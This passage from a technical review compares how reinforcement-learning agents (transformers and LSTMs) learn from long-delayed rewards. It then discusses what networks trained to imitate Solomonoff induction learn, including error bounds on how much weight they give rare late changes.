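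The transformer agent solved the passive maze at every memory length tested, from 50 to 1,500 steps, while the LSTM agent began to fail at 250. Both failed at 250 steps in the active maze. Ni and colleagues note that the transformer had enough memory for this task and reached the junction, so credit assignment is the likely obstacle. Transformers did better than LSTMs at credit-assignment lengths of around 100. Adding layers also helped at that length but not in the longer mazes, and four layers were no better than two.

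Even memory was difficult to learn when the reward for remembering was a small part of the total. In a task with images, the agent saw a colour, collected apples for immediate rewards and then had to choose the door of that colour. At memory lengths above 120, the transformer chose correctly only slightly more often than the LSTM, and both were close to the one-in-three success rate of guessing.

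These were small networks, and later results for transformers are mixed. In *Memo* (2025), an agent that relied only on recurrent memory took ten times as long as a transformer with full context to first reach the maximum average reward in a long T-maze. *ALER* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for a maze with a series of corridors, each two to five steps long. With one, three and five corridors, a transformer agent called GTrXL succeeded in 47, 15 and 4 per cent of episodes, while an LSTM agent succeeded every time.

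Delays that short would fit in almost any context window. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that GTrXL had low success even when its context was longer than the whole episode. The paper suggests that rare rewards may make this agent unstable, since it did well on another task with regular rewards and penalties. A direct path for the gradient does not help much when the agent gets too little feedback.

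Waide and Lieck's experiments give some idea of how the amount of training grows with the delay. Their agent learns from 10,000 perfect demonstrations, so it doesn't have to discover good actions from reward, but it does have to learn what to remember. The table, calculated from their results, shows the average number of training batches before the agent first scored perfectly. A memory head is one of several copies of the memory network that run in parallel.

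| Wait, in steps | Batches, one memory head | Batches, four memory heads |
|---|---|---|
| 11–15 | 1,425 | 875 |
| 46–50 | 3,050 | 1,850 |
| 96–100 | 15,000 | 10,650 |

Doubling the delay from about 50 steps to about 100 required five or six times as much training. The true factor may be larger, because the averages count failed runs as if they had succeeded at the end of training, and with one head the average at the longest delay equals the full training period. If training time grew logarithmically with delay, it would have risen by less than a fifth. Three ranges of delay are too few to show whether the growth is exponential.

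This agent processes the record in blocks, and no gradient passes between blocks. Waide and Lieck conclude that it must first find, by chance, a pattern in its memory that carries the instruction far enough, and that training can then strengthen the pattern. More heads give it more chances to find one. *Momentum*, a running total of past memory updates, also carries traces of the instruction forward. With momentum, all runs succeeded at waits of about 50 steps and 40 per cent at about 100. Without momentum, no runs succeeded within the same amount of training.

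*MemReader* (2026) describes how hard it is to know which of a language-model agent's actions deserve credit when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. Its method also rewards intermediate steps, which shortens the delay that training must bridge, but the paper does not measure how the difficulty grows with the delay. The difficulty of learning from delayed feedback therefore appears to grow faster than logarithmically with the delay in the small agents that researchers have tested, and its growth in large language models is unknown.

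### Networks trained to imitate Solomonoff induction

A network might also learn from its data how much weight to give long delays. Suppose each training sequence comes from a randomly chosen source, where w gives the probability of each source. The predictor with the lowest average loss is then the Bayesian mixture of the sources with w as its prior. If the sources are random programs, that mixture is a version of the Solomonoff prior.

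Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this with programs in a seven-instruction variant of Brainfuck. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept at most 256 output symbols. They trained several types of recurrent network and transformer, each in three sizes, for 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences.

Larger networks predicted better, and all of them had losses below a loose upper limit on the loss of an ideal Solomonoff predictor. Their losses were higher on sequences from longer programs, as one would expect if they had learned something like a description-length prior. But because the limit is loose, the networks could still differ greatly from the ideal predictor, and Grau-Moya and colleagues do not claim that they reproduce its universality.

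The same study trained networks on data from random context trees with a maximum depth of 24. The largest transformer matched context-tree weighting, the optimal predictor for this data, and the largest LSTM came close. Context-tree weighting penalises long lags heavily, so networks can also learn a steep penalty from such data.

The experiment with random programs provides little evidence about long delays, because no training sequence was longer than 256 symbols. The transformers failed to extend what they had learned to test sequences of 1,024 symbols. Rare programs may also be missing from the training data. If each sequence comes from a fresh random program, one with a probability of 2^−30 has only about a 6 per cent chance of appearing among 64 million sequences, so the network would probably have to predict its output by generalising from other programs.

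Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how far such a network can go wrong. Let η be the number of bits by which its average loss exceeds that of the ideal mixture, and let w be the prior weight of the true source. The network's total squared error on that source is at most about

1.1 × (log2(1/w) + η/w).

For a source with a weight of 2^−48 and an η of only 0.001, the second term is about 280 billion, whereas the ideal mixture's total error would be at most 33. Li and Teng prove that errors of order η/w can occur for infinitely many sources. They take an opening that is very rare in the training data and replace the predictions after it with coin tosses. If the opening has a probability of 2^−48, replacing the next million predictions adds less than four billionths of a bit to the average loss. Averaged over all sources by weight, the extra error is only of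 order η.

A late change is one of these rare events. Suppose the ideal mixture gives all late changes together a weight of one in a million, and a network gives them a thousandth of that. The network loses about ten extra bits when a late change occurs, or about 0.00001 bits per sequence on average. If it instead gives them a thousand times too much weight, it loses about 0.0014 bits per sequence on average. Differences this small would be hard to detect in training, so a network can predict almost perfectly on average while giving late changes far more or far less weight than a description-length prior would. How much weight trained networks actually give them is unknown.
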